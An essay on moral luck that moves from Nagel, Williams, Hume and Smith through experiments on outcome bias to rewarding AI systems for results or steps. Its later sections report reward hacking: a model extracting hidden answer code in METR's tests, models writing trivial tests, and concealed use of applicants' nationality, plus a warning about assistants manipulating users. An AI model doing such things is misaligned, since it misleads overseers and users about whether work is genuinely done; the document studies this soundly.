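Nagel's bath example may come close. You have carelessly left the water running with your baby in the bath. As you run up the stairs, you know that if the baby has drowned you have done something awful, and that if not you have merely been careless. You are judging yourself, so you know your own state of mind. You also reach both verdicts before you know what happened, so they don't seem to result from the shock of a death. Enoch and Marmor could reply that "something awful" describes what happened rather than how guilty you are. But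 many parents would feel that it describes both, and it is hard to see what further evidence could settle the matter.

Hartman, whose criticisms of Driver concerned luck in the effects of a trait, defends moral luck in a 2017 book that opens with the chapter *The Problem of Moral Luck*. He says moral luck must affect a person's praise or blame *positively*, meaning that it adds to what the person deserves. For example, a drunk driver becomes more blameworthy because someone was standing where he swerved. If a push makes a woman step on your toes, she has bad luck, but it isn't moral luck because the push removes her responsibility.

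People who share this view have a good argument against anyone who rejects luck in results but accepts other kinds. If Brian can't be more to blame than Arnold because he didn't control where the pedestrian was, then a collaborator can't be more to blame than an emigrant to Argentina who would have done the same, because he didn't control where he lived. For the same reason, we would have to ignore timidity and kindness. We would end up with either Zimmerman's view, on which we are all guilty of things we never thought of doing, or Nagel's, on which nobody deserves praise or blame for anything. If these conclusions are unacceptable, lack of control can't always cancel what people deserve, and we need some other reason to treat Arnold and Brian alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a formidable task to find a principled way to separate kinds of luck.

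Hume has a principle of this sort, since Brian's recklessness is part of his character and the pedestrian's position is not. But Hume's principle is about virtue, and the defenders of moral luck are talking about what people deserve. Someone could accept both claims and say that Brian is no worse a man than Arnold but deserves more blame for what he did that night.

### The lorry driver and the painter

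Williams approached the subject through the feelings of the person who has had the luck. In a passage that the website Information Philosopher reproduces, he says he will appeal to our experience of certain situations rather than to moral opinions. He doesn't claim that living without such feelings would be impossible, but he thinks we would have to rebuild our sentiments and our view of ourselves on a very large scale.

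Williams's best-known example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander can't, however much the bystander grieves. Williams calls this agent-regret. It involves the thought that it would have been much better if *I* had acted otherwise, and it may lead the driver to offer the family compensation. People will feel sorry for him and try to comfort him, but they will see that he has a special relation to the death, which doesn't disappear when they tell him it wasn't his fault.

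Adam Smith had described much the same feeling in the man who is "piacular", but he considered its sense of guilt fallacious. Nagel doesn't count the blameless lorry driver as a case of moral bad luck either, because the driver will feel terrible but need not reproach himself. Nagel counts it as one only if the driver was slightly negligent and would have blamed himself much less if no child had run into the road.

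Enoch and Marmor accept that people in the driver's position should usually feel agent-regret. But they question whether this shows that he is blameworthy, since by Williams's own account a person can feel it while knowing that he did nothing wrong. They suggest that the feeling comes partly from doubt, because the driver can always wonder whether he was going a little too fast. To test this, they imagine a person who must choose between two handles that she can't tell apart. One will save a hundred people who are about to die, and the other does nothing. She pulls the wrong one, and the people die. Since she knows for certain that she wasn't at fault, Enoch and Marmor find it much less clear that she ought to feel agent-regret.

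The example is not quite a fair test, because it changes more than her certainty. The people were going to die anyway and her handle did nothing, so she only failed to save them, whereas the lorry driver's vehicle killed the child. If the handle had released a gas that killed a hundred otherwise safe people, many of us would expect her to feel something like the driver's regret, even though she couldn't have known.

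Williams's other famous example is a painter, loosely modelled on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his wife and children to devote himself to art. The painter can't know in advance whether he has the talent, and Williams thinks that only success could justify his choice. He distinguishes two ways the painter might fail. An injury on the journey to Tahiti could stop him from painting, but it wouldn't show that he had been wrong about himself. If he arrived safely and painted badly, that would show that the whole project was a mistake.

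The injured Gauguin is like the prisoner, since an accident has kept his talent from producing anything. Hume would still esteem the talent, which he counts among the natural abilities. On Williams's view, the injury doesn't prove Gauguin wrong, but he still lacks the justification that painting great pictures would have given him. Hume and Williams can both be right, because Hume is judging Gauguin's talent and Williams is judging whether he was justified in leaving his family.

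Nagel objects that Williams hasn't shown that this justification is *moral*. Gauguin's deepest feelings about his choice may depend on how his paintings turn out, but his wife and children needn't accept that as an excuse. If the judgment were moral, Nagel says, Gauguin could have stated it in advance, for example as "if I become a great painter, I will be justified by success". Williams's example may therefore show only that people's most basic feelings about their lives aren't always moral.

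In *Williams, Smith, and the Peculiarity of Piacularity*, Simon Blackburn gives a similar answer to Williams's fear that moral luck makes our moral concepts incoherent. He separates gratitude and regret from moral assessment. The lorry driver is right to feel a regret that a bystander doesn't, and we are also right to call him innocent. These would conflict only if his regret included a judgment of how well he had behaved. Likewise, the father can be grateful to the town doctor without judging which doctor is the better man.

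Some feelings about luck may even be admirable. The philosopher Susan Wolf describes a nameless virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even when one isn't strictly responsible for them. She compares it to generosity, because it means giving more than justice requires. A driver who killed a child and then shrugged would lack this virtue, though he might be no more to blame than any other driver. Critics answer that this doesn't describe all our reactions. When two drivers have been equally careless and one kills someone, we tend to think that he is more to blame, not merely hope that he will blame himself more. If so, Blackburn's distinction can explain our feelings about the innocent lorry driver, but it doesn't fully explain our feelings about the careless one.

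### Punishing failed attempts

The dispute has practical consequences in criminal law. The United States generally punishes attempted murder less severely than murder, as most countries did in Smith's time. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why we should punish a criminal less because he happened to cause no harm, when he "may be equally dangerous and equally wicked". The Model Penal Code, an influential American model for legislators, prescribes the same punishment for attempts as for completed crimes, at least for some offences.

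Many people who deny moral luck would support such a reform, but they can also look for reasons other than blame to keep the difference in punishment. The American philosopher David Lewis proposed an unusual one in 1989. He asks us to imagine a court that sentences everyone convicted of attempted murder to a lottery. Losers get the heavy punishment and winners get the light one. Whatever the result, the court has treated equally guilty people equally, because it exposed each of them to the same risk.

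Lewis suggests that our present practice is a disguised lottery of this kind. Suppose that 30% of people who shoot at an enemy kill him, that a killer gets 20 years in prison, and that a man who misses gets 5. Everyone who fires then faces a 30% chance of 20 years and a 70% chance of 5, an average of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 years. The path of the bullet determines the sentence, as the draw would in an open lottery. A better marksman, who kills 90% of the time, faces an average of 18.5 years, which seems fitting because he puts his victim in more danger.

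If Lewis is right, the law can punish murder more severely than attempted murder without implying that the murderer is more wicked. His comparison shows only that the present practice is no more unjust than an open lottery with the same odds, and he doesn't claim to have shown that either is just. That may not reassure us much. If a judge drew straws to decide whether a prisoner should serve 5 years or 20, many people would be outraged, and the victim's family would hardly feel better on hearing that the draw had been fair. They want the killer to serve 20 years because someone is dead, whereas a lottery that imposed 20 years would do so for a reason unrelated to the death.

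## Do people in fact judge by results?

Hume thought that people easily set luck aside when they judge someone. Smith thought that they agree in general that they should, but fail to do so in nearly every particular case. Both relied mostly on examples. Psychologists have since tested this by giving people stories in which someone makes the same choice with the same knowledge and only the result differs.

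### The same operation, with and without a death

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, chest pain has forced a man of 55 to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average they gave it 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

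Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. They excluded cases in which a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision. If we don't know what a physician knew, a death may suggest that he overlooked something. But these students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, including the 8%, so the death gave them no evidence about the quality of his thinking.

Each student saw both versions of a story, separated by other stories. In 44% of the pairs they rated the successful decision higher, in 9% they rated the unsuccessful one higher, and in 46% they gave the same rating, often because they remembered their first answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they ought to take results into account. Seven said no, but these seven still showed the bias, including four who believed they had ignored the results.

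Medical stories leave some room for doubt about what the physician knew, so another 40 people judged gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man can have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the safe $200, they rated his choice higher if they learned that he would have lost the gamble (15.1) than if he would have won it (9.3).

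In another experiment, people preferred a lucky decision-maker to a better one. The 111 subjects were taking Baron's own course on thinking and decision-making. Each read about a student who twice chose a deck of cards to draw from for herself and the subject, and a red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the student drew from the unknown deck, put the card back, and then switched to the half-red deck. If every mix is equally likely, a red card from the unknown deck raises the chance of another red card to about two thirds, and a black card lowers it to about one third. So switching made sense after a loss but was a mistake after a win. Yet when the student won both times, 13 subjects became more willing to let her decide for them again and 1 became less willing. When she lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

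Twenty students are a small sample, and Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass story online with 692 people. They published their plan of analysis in advance and showed each person only one version. People rated the decision 1.78 on average when the man lived and 0.68 when he died. Most people who read that he died still thought it right to operate, but they were less sure. The gap was larger than in the original study, though the designs differ too much for an exact comparison. No group rated the decision without learning the result, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them.

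Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of decisions, which isn't obviously a moral question. Hume might not have minded, since he treated good sense as a virtue, like kindness. But Smith was writing about merit and demerit, and to test his claims we need to know what people think a person deserves.

### Wrongness and punishment

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, asked different groups of people different moral questions about the same stories. In one story, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds one end. Cushman independently varied three things: whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will reach it, and whether the heat does reach it or her partner happens to let go. Each person answered one kind of question about eight stories, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first three experiments had 1,120 participants, 160 for each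 question.

Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the average ratings came from each of the three factors:

| Question | What Jenny believed | What Jenny wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was her behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

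The remaining variation came from combinations of the factors and from error. The exact percentages depend on the stories, since a worse injury would presumably have made the result count for more. But everyone judged the same stories, so it is significant that the result mattered about seven times as much for blame and punishment as for wrongness.

Smith was writing about what people deserve, and there he seems to have been right about the size of the effect. When Jenny tried to burn her partner and failed, people lowered their ratings of blame and punishment more than their ratings of wrongness, much as Smith said they do for a man who fires a pistol at his enemy and misses. When she burned her partner by accident, without wanting or expecting to, people blamed her slightly, which looks like Smith's "shadow" of demerit.

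A third experiment produced a stranger result. Jenny tries to burn her partner, who lets go of the hot metal in time but is then hurt by picking up a different piece. People blamed Jenny *less* than when nobody was hurt, and thought she deserved less punishment. Their ratings of how wrong her act was changed little. Enoch and Marmor's White is in much the same position, since he found his intended victim already dead, and they think this makes him no less to blame.

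Cushman explains this by proposing that we judge in two ways. We can start from a harm and look for the person who caused it, or start from an action and look at the state of mind behind it. When the partner burns herself on other metal, people look for the cause of the burn, find that it wasn't Jenny, and clear her. When nobody is hurt, there is no harm to explain, so people judge her by what she intended. This fits Smith's idea that pain arouses resentment before we ask what anyone meant, though Smith was describing a feeling and Cushman's ratings don't measure what people felt.

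Russell doubted that Smith's irregularity is fixed in human nature, because children learn not to be angry with stones. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) found that between the ages of 4 and 8, children come to judge more by what a person intended and less by what happened. The change appears first in how naughty they think someone is, and only later in how much punishment they think he deserves. Adults still connect punishment with harm, so if people grow out of the irregularity, they do so faster for some judgments than for others.

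### Seeing both cases at once

In Cushman's experiments, no one read the same story with two different endings. People who read only that Jenny burned her partner's hand can't notice that they would have judged her more mildly if the story had ended differently. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) let people compare two endings, using a version of Nagel's bath example. Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing by a full bath while she answers the phone, and returns after five minutes to find him drowned. Beth does exactly the same and finds her son where she left him.

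First, 196 people each read about either Anna or Beth. Another 95 read about both and rated each mother separately. The table gives the gap between Anna's and Beth's ratings in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. A gap of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large.

| Judgment | Gap when each person saw one mother | Gap when each person saw both | Share of people who saw both and rated them equally |
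|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blameworthiness | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Most people who could compare the mothers judged them equally blameworthy, and a minority produced the remaining gap. When Kneer and Machery asked 89 other people directly whether Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, 87% agreed, but only 52% agreed that she deserved just as much punishment. They repeated the experiment with a toymaker who uses untested paint that may contain lead. Of the 320 people who read both versions, 83% found the toymaker whose paint killed three children no more blameworthy than the one whose paint was harmless, and 55% would have punished them equally.

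Comparing Anna with Beth resembles what Hume says we do when we judge a character. We know that fortune could have been different, so we leave it out. A person who reads about Anna alone has to imagine someone like Beth. Kneer and Machery presented both cases to their participants, and most of them then had no trouble setting the drowning aside. If Hume's "easy" effort of thought means the effort of someone who already has both cases in mind, the experiment supports him. But in ordinary life we rarely hear about people like Beth, because nobody reports an uneventful bath.

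Participants who see two nearly identical stories may also guess what the experiment is about and try to look consistent. Anna's story always came first, so some may have copied their first answer, as Baron and Hershey's students did. Either effect would weaken the evidence that people *feel* the same about the two mothers. It matters less for Hume's view, because he thought that our feelings often lag behind our verdicts, and that we correct the verdicts partly to make them agree with one another.

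Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophical puzzle of moral luck in results doesn't arise, because few people have the conflicting intuitions that create it. That conclusion is hasty, because more than a third of those who saw both mothers wanted to punish them differently, and Nagel's argument would still need an answer even if only a minority shared his reaction to the bath. But their findings are evidence against Smith's claim that everyone feels a difference, at least when people are asked who is more to blame.

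Kneer and Machery's findings also conflict with Cushman's. In his studies, people's ratings of blame were similar to their ratings of punishment, but in Kneer and Machery's they were similar to ratings of wrongness. Cushman suggested to them that the wording of the questions may explain the difference, because he had asked how much "blame" someone deserved and they had asked how "blameworthy" the person was. People may blame Anna for the death, in the sense that she caused it, without thinking she is a worse mother than Beth.

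### Did the agent seem careless?

To find out why the result matters to people who see only one case, Kneer and Machery had another 566 participants each read about either Anna or Beth. People thought that the two mothers had known equally little about the danger. But those who read that the child drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% for those who read that he was safe. They also agreed more strongly that the mother *should* have believed an accident was likely. The statistical analysis suggests that the drowning makes the accident seem more probable, which makes the mother seem more careless, which in turn makes her behaviour seem worse.

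In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it would have seemed to others who didn't know, an effect called hindsight bias. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń report ten experiments with 2,043 people in which harmful results raised the perceived probability of harm, and with it the negligence and guilt that people saw in the agent. Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the change in perceived probability is a distortion of thinking, and they tested three ways to reduce it.

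Some of these changes may not be mistakes. One death in the operating theatre gives us some reason to suspect the surgeon, and a drowning gives us some reason to think the bath was dangerous. The story of Anna doesn't say how likely two-year-olds are to climb into a bath, so readers have to estimate this and may reasonably use the drowning to do so. But to judge Anna, we need to ask how likely this should have seemed to her as she went to the phone. We would be wrong to learn about baths from her child's death and then blame her for not already knowing.

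Hindsight can't be the whole explanation either. Baron and Hershey told people that 8% of patients die in the operation, and a roulette wheel has known odds, yet the result still affected people's ratings. Some may not have believed the figures, as Baron and Hershey admit. In the bath story, hindsight accounted for only part of the result's effect on ratings of wrongness and punishment. In the toymaker story, it seemed to account for the whole effect on wrongness and blame, but only part of the effect on punishment. Nobes et al. (2023) point out that most studies in this field vary only intention and result, and so leave out negligence. Some of what looked like a direct response to harm in the earlier work may therefore have been a judgment, accurate or not, about how careful the person had been.

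Smith thought that we resent the unlucky man more because he has caused pain, even though we know he is no more at fault. Hindsight would explain this irregularity differently. If Kneer and Machery are right, people who see only Anna's case don't know that she is no more at fault than Beth. They are mistaken about the facts, and can correct the mistake without having to overcome a feeling. Smith's explanation still seems to suit punishment, where many people go on distinguishing the two mothers after comparing them.

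### Judging the person

These experiments mostly test judgments of acts, while Hume's claim is about character. The psychologists Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and Daniel Diermeier argued in 2015 that ordinary moral judgment is largely about persons, and that people attend to acts for what they reveal about character. Their evidence includes cases in which people judge the act and the person differently. In one, people compared a man who beats his unfaithful girlfriend with a man who beats her cat instead. They thought that beating the girlfriend was the worse act but that beating the cat showed a worse character. Although beating the cat does less harm, it seemed to them to reveal more cruelty.

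This pattern fits Hume's view that actions are signs of something lasting in the mind, but people may still let luck affect how they read those signs. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, note that judgments of character, like those of blame and praise, have their own weighting of state of mind and results. They also describe "backwards inference", in which people infer from a result what someone must have had in mind.

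One of Baron and Hershey's experiments tested whether people judge a lasting quality, a physician's competence, by results. They asked 29 people to predict how good a decision-maker a physician would be in future, from 0 for the least competent in the United States to 100 for the most competent. They told participants that the physician knew no more than they did and that other staff performed the operations, so a death couldn't show that he was clumsy. Even after the researchers dropped the ratings of anyone who thought that the result should count, physicians were rated 3.4 points higher on average after good results. In 62% of the pairs, though, people gave the same rating after good and bad results. Some of those who defended counting results treated luck itself as a trait, which Hume's argument about the prisoner assumes nobody does. One wrote that a good result showed that the physician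 "has good luck with his decisions".

### What the evidence says about Hume and Smith

Smith claimed that everyone accepts the equitable maxim in general terms. Kneer and Machery described two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind, with results that differ only by chance. About 80% of their participants agreed that both are equally blameworthy and that their actions are equally wrong, and 64% that they deserve equal punishment. Aiyer and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since only 44 of their participants said that they should *not* take the result into account in evaluating the decision. But these participants answered after rating a single decision with a single result, so nothing in the question drew their attention to luck. Perhaps people accept the maxim when someone states it as a comparison but don't think of it otherwise.

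The evidence supports Smith's other claim, that our feelings hardly ever follow the maxim in particular cases, more strongly for punishment than for blame, and more strongly when people see one case than when they see two. Smith also said that a man who tries and fails to commit a crime feels much less guilty than if he had succeeded. In *Do You Feel the Same*, Frisch, Kneer and colleagues (2020) asked 950 people to imagine themselves as the person who acts, the victim or a bystander. The result of the act affected their moral judgments about equally in all three roles. This supports Smith, but only for imagined guilt.

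The same finding is a problem for Hume's comparison of fortune with distance. If offenders, victims and bystanders all judge the unlucky person more harshly, taking up a standpoint they share won't remove the effect. Comparing Anna with Beth does reduce it, so correcting for fortune seems to depend on imagining that events had gone differently for the same person, rather than on leaving our own position.

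All of these experiments concern people who act and have good or bad luck with the results. None includes anyone like the prisoner, who never gets a chance to act, so they don't show whether people would rate him as highly as the town doctor. Most of the stories also involve harm, so they are less informative about gratitude and praise. The participants were mainly Westerners, as Kneer and Machery acknowledge about their own, so the results are weak evidence for claims that Hume and Smith made about human nature.

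### When the agent is a machine

Hume thought we can praise the prisoner because we see his kind disposition even though it produces no results. People may be less willing to look past a machine's results. For their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*, César Hidalgo and colleagues gave two groups the same stories, with a human as the agent for one group and a machine for the other. They concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results.

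Suppose a physician and a computer program both recommend the bypass, and both patients die. If this pattern holds, people will partly excuse the physician because he was trying to help, but they won't excuse the program. One possible reason is that people don't believe a program has intentions, so they can judge it only by the result. Another is that they treat one failure as stronger evidence against a program, since it will presumably make the same recommendation for every similar patient, whereas a physician may reconsider. This second reason would be sound if the recommendation were bad. But with an 8% risk and five more years of life to gain, the recommendation may be just as good for the next patient, in which case the death is no more evidence against the program than against the physician.

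The book came out before millions of people began talking with AI systems. Someone who talks to such a system every day may be more likely to think it has intentions, and so to judge it more as she would judge a person. That could make her fairer to a system whose sound advice turned out badly by chance, but also more lenient towards one that only sounded well-meaning.

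## Should an AI system be rewarded for its results or for its steps?

People who hear that a computer program's patient has died judge the finished program once, whereas its developers judge it much earlier and far more often, and their judgments change what it does.

Many such programs are language models, which produce text piece by piece after learning from a very large amount of human writing. Developers improve them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a person or another program scores the attempt with a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and the others less likely. After many rounds, the model has acquired whatever habits earned the most reward, and these may not be the habits its developers wanted. The reward can depend on the final result, which is called outcome-based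 training, or on the steps the model takes to get there, which is called process-based training.

### One problem, two rewards

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a problem about how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out, and goes out three times a day. The paper's model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the right answer, 12.

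The table shows the outcome reward and the process reward for this solution and two invented ones. The outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The process reward is the share of steps that a checker accepts.

| Solution | First step | Second step | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 6 masks a day | "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | ½ |
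| With a slip | 6 masks a day | Two days, so 6 × 2 = 14 | 0 | ½ |
| Sound | 6 masks a day | Two days, so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome reward treats the model's muddled solution like the sound one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a right answer reached by muddled reasoning as "correct by luck". A patient can likewise recover after a doctor prescribes the wrong treatment. The process reward distinguishes the two solutions. It also shows where the solution with the slip went wrong, whereas with an outcome reward of 0 the training procedure needs many attempts to find which step was wrong.

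According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to collect when a program can check the answer. Process rewards give more detail, but they are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit.

### What an average over many attempts measures

Luck matters less as attempts add up. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero almost entirely by results. The model earned reward for a right final answer and for setting out its work in a fixed format, however good or bad its reasoning was. It attempted each question 16 times, and the training procedure compared each attempt with the rest of the group:

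> score of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose, ignoring the format, that 8 of the 16 attempts reason soundly and 8 guess, and that 7 of the sound attempts and 1 of the guesses reach the right answer. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every right answer scores (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and every wrong one scores −1. The lucky guess is therefore rewarded and the unlucky sound attempt is penalized. But the sound attempts score 7 − 1 = +6 in total, while the guesses score 1 − 7 = −6. Over many questions, training strengthens sound reasoning because it usually reaches the right answer.

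Outcome-based training therefore has something in common with Hume's way of judging. Hume esteems kindness for its usual results, and a habit's average reward also measures a tendency. It is calculated in the same way as the value of a readiness to stop for strangers. The training tasks take the place of the usual circumstances, except that somebody has chosen the tasks.

Over 10,400 rounds of 512 attempts each, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer solutions that checked earlier steps and tried other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for either. But its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, presumably because an illegible solution could still end in the right answer. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one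 language, which slightly lowered performance.

A habit that works on the training tasks may fail elsewhere. In the collection of school problems that Uesato and colleagues used, every answer is a whole number. A model that rounded all its answers would lose nothing in training, but it would be wrong whenever the answer was a fraction, as it often is when splitting a bill. One of their models got 17.8% of the school problems wrong and 64.6% of the problems from a more advanced collection. The new problems were harder, so this doesn't prove that the model had picked up bad habits. But the other models did about as badly on them, whichever kind of training they had received, so rewarding steps doesn't guarantee good habits outside the training tasks either.

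### Right answers with bad reasoning

Uesato and colleagues also measured how often the reasoning behind a right answer contained a mistake. They trained versions of one language model in different ways and tested them on 1,319 school problems. People then checked the reasoning behind 200 right answers from each version. In the table, "judge" means a second model whose scores the researchers used to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. It was trained only on whether final answers were right.

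| How the model learned | Wrong answers | Right answers with a mistake in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| From its own attempts that reached the right answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From its own right answers, with a judge choosing | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From solutions written by people, with a judge choosing | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the models that had learned from people's worked solutions made fewer mistakes in the steps leading to right answers. The second comparison is less certain, because the checkers often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both checkers had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one were enough.

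Although the judge was trained only on final answers, its verdicts on steps surprisingly matched people's verdicts 85% of the time, and matched the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the judge than working out the answer. When they rewarded a model for the judge's score instead of for right answers, the share of right answers with mistakes in their steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. So a judge can learn from many results which steps are good.

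*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that models rewarded only for a correct verdict on a whole solution can also become better at finding the first mistake. The gains were smaller when the models assessed attempts at tasks that involve acting, such as gathering information, where accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points. Such attempts often fail because the system left something out, so there may be no visibly wrong step to find.

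Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is a favourable case for rewarding results, because bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. But if a company rewards an assistant for users' reported satisfaction, manipulating users may be a very good way to earn the reward.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI made a larger comparison on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as right, wrong or unclear, and a model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was right. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so one bad step can give the whole solution a low score. For example, five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, but if one of them falls to 0.2, the score falls to 0.16.

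When this judge chose among many attempts by a model based on GPT-4, it picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a judge that had learned from final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two judges had learned from different sets of solutions, but the judge of steps also did better in a smaller experiment that gave both the same set. Lightman and colleagues showed that checking steps makes a better judge, but they never rewarded the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether rewarding steps makes a model better at solving problems.

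### How long a task can a cheating model do?

Averaging results over many attempts removes the effect of luck, but it can still reward a bad method that works every time, and for AI systems that method is often cheating. In Driver's example of the Mutors, beating children reliably lengthens their lives, which raises the same problem for judging traits by their effects.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can run. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure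 it*.

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting faults in the test, or by using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts:

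| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

How cheating is scored can change a model's time horizon, the length of task at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose the model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours, and it solves 3 fairly, fails 2 and cheats on 5. Its success rate is 30% (3 of 10) if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule. The rate is 60% (3 of 5) if the attempts with cheating are left out, and 80% (8 of 10) if cheating counts as success. Eight-hour tasks are therefore too long for the model under METR's usual rule but within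 its reach under the other two.

Counting cheating as success takes only the result into account. METR usually counts it as failure, which takes the steps into account as well. This rule suits people who want to rely on the model, because a customer who needs working software gains nothing from a program that found the answer key. But it can underrate the model's ability. An attempt in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem fairly, just as a doctor's lack of cures while he is alone in a prison cell doesn't show whether he could have cured anyone.

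Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, even though it seems to take this uncertainty into account. Excluding them also means treating the remaining attempts as a fair sample. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise do, the remaining attempts will make it look better than it is.

METR adds that the amount of cheating may depend on the exact wording of the instructions. So the tendency to cheat, like the usefulness of kindness, depends on which circumstances we average over. If a developer rewarded results in training using a test with the same faults, successful cheating would receive as much reward as honest work, and more attempts would only strengthen the tendency to cheat.

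### Approving a step before its result

A developer could try to reward the steps that lead up to cheating less, but only if somebody recognises them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for cases in which nobody does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for everything that follows it:

> credit for a step = its own reward + the rewards expected from later steps

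Their method, which they developed at Google DeepMind, replaces the last term:

> credit for a step = its own reward + an overseer's approval

In MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), the overseer approves a step according to how useful it seems likely to be for the rest of the task, without seeing its results. Training optimizes only for approval of the current step, so any foresight comes from the overseer.

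In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for covering the whole problem. As an invented example, suppose that easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1 for correctness, and that the code then earns 1 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the easy tests with 1 + 1 = 2 and the thorough ones with 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so it teaches the model to write easy tests. MONA credits the tests only with their own score, which is 1 in both cases, so the model has no reason to prefer the easy ones.

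Farquhar and colleagues found what this reasoning predicts. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, earned high rewards, and produced code that did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards, but its code did much better on the separate tests. Both methods used the same scores, so MONA's advantage didn't come from extra information.

The overseer is somewhat like Hume's spectator, who doesn't wait to see whether a kind man helps anyone. An overseer who hasn't seen the result also can't be swayed by it, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, who were swayed when they learned that the patient had died. But the overseer approves only of one step, whereas Hume's spectator approves of a lasting disposition.

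The method works only if the approval is independent of the result. In an experiment with loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model finish the task and based their approval of the first step on the outcome. The cheating that MONA had prevented, a concealed use of the applicant's nationality, came back. An overseer who always waited for the real result before approving anything would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

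MONA has drawbacks too. A model learns only plans whose value the overseer can see, so it would probably miss brilliant ones that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, making a move that top players took for a blunder until the game was over. MONA also can't prevent single-step cheating, and although it removes an incentive to cheat over several steps, it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited. They offered it for much more capable systems, whose plans people may not understand.

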